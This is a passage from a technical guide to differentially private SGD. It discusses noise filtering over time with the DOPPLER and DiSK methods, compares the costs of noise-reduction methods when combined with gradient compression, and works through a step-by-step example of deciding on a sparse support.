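The gradient usually changes slowly from step to step, while the noise in DP-SGD is independent at each step. Averaging recent noisy updates therefore removes more noise than signal. For example, giving the running average a weight of 0.9 and the new update 0.1 cuts the noise energy per step by a factor of 19. However, the average lags behind when the gradient changes direction. Small step sizes already average out much of the noise, so this averaging should help most when steps are large.

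Shanmugam and colleagues describe two such methods. DOPPLER applies a low-pass filter, which keeps slow changes and suppresses fast ones, and it improved accuracy by 3 to 10 points in the DOPPLER paper's tests. DiSK applies a simplified Kalman filter, which adjusts the weight given to each new update during training. Shanmugam and colleagues combined orthogonalisation with DOPPLER and reached 50.3% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 4, more than 20 points below the result De and colleagues got with ordinary DP-SGD.

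#### Costs and combinations

The last column of the table is our own reasoning. Zhang and Xie call correlated noise and filtering complementary to sparsification, but they do not test the combinations.

| Method | Main cost | With compression |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | More computation or fewer steps | Works, but gains less once compression has removed most of the noise |
| More people | Collecting the data | Works, but the full update catches up as noise falls |
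| Public pretraining | No protection for the public data | Works, but noise may already do little harm in fine-tuning |
| Correlated noise | Storing or regenerating old noise; limits on repeat participation | Works with a fixed support; a new support breaks the cancellation |
| Filtering over time | Memory for past updates; lag | Works with a fixed support; a new support needs a new average |

### Deciding for the running example

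The example has d = 1,000,000, n = 1,000, C = 1 and σ = 1. We again assume that the true update has length 0.3.

1. **Compare noise with signal.** The noise has length 1, so its energy is about 11 times that of the update. Compression could help.
2. **Try a larger batch.** With n = 2,000 and half as many steps, the formula of Bu and colleagues allows σ of about 1.27 at the same ε. The noise length falls to 0.64 and progress per step more than doubles, but with half the steps the overall gain is only about 11%.
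3. **Test a support.** Run about 100 ordinary DP-SGD steps, pick the 10,000 coordinates with the highest scores, and measure their energy on later noisy updates. Below about 15% of the total, keep the full update. At 50%, the support makes about five times as much progress per step, and the batch should stay at 1,000, because a larger one would now cost more in lost steps than it saves in noise.
4. **Check the privacy.** Charge the warm-up and any tuning on private data. Replay the code on neighbouring datasets, then audit it with canaries inside the support.
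5. **Measure the gain.** Compare against a retuned full update, a random support of the same size, and a two-phase run that keeps every coordinate. Use about eight seeds on public data and report each class separately. If the learned support does not beat all three by more than the variation between runs, use the simplest method that does as well.
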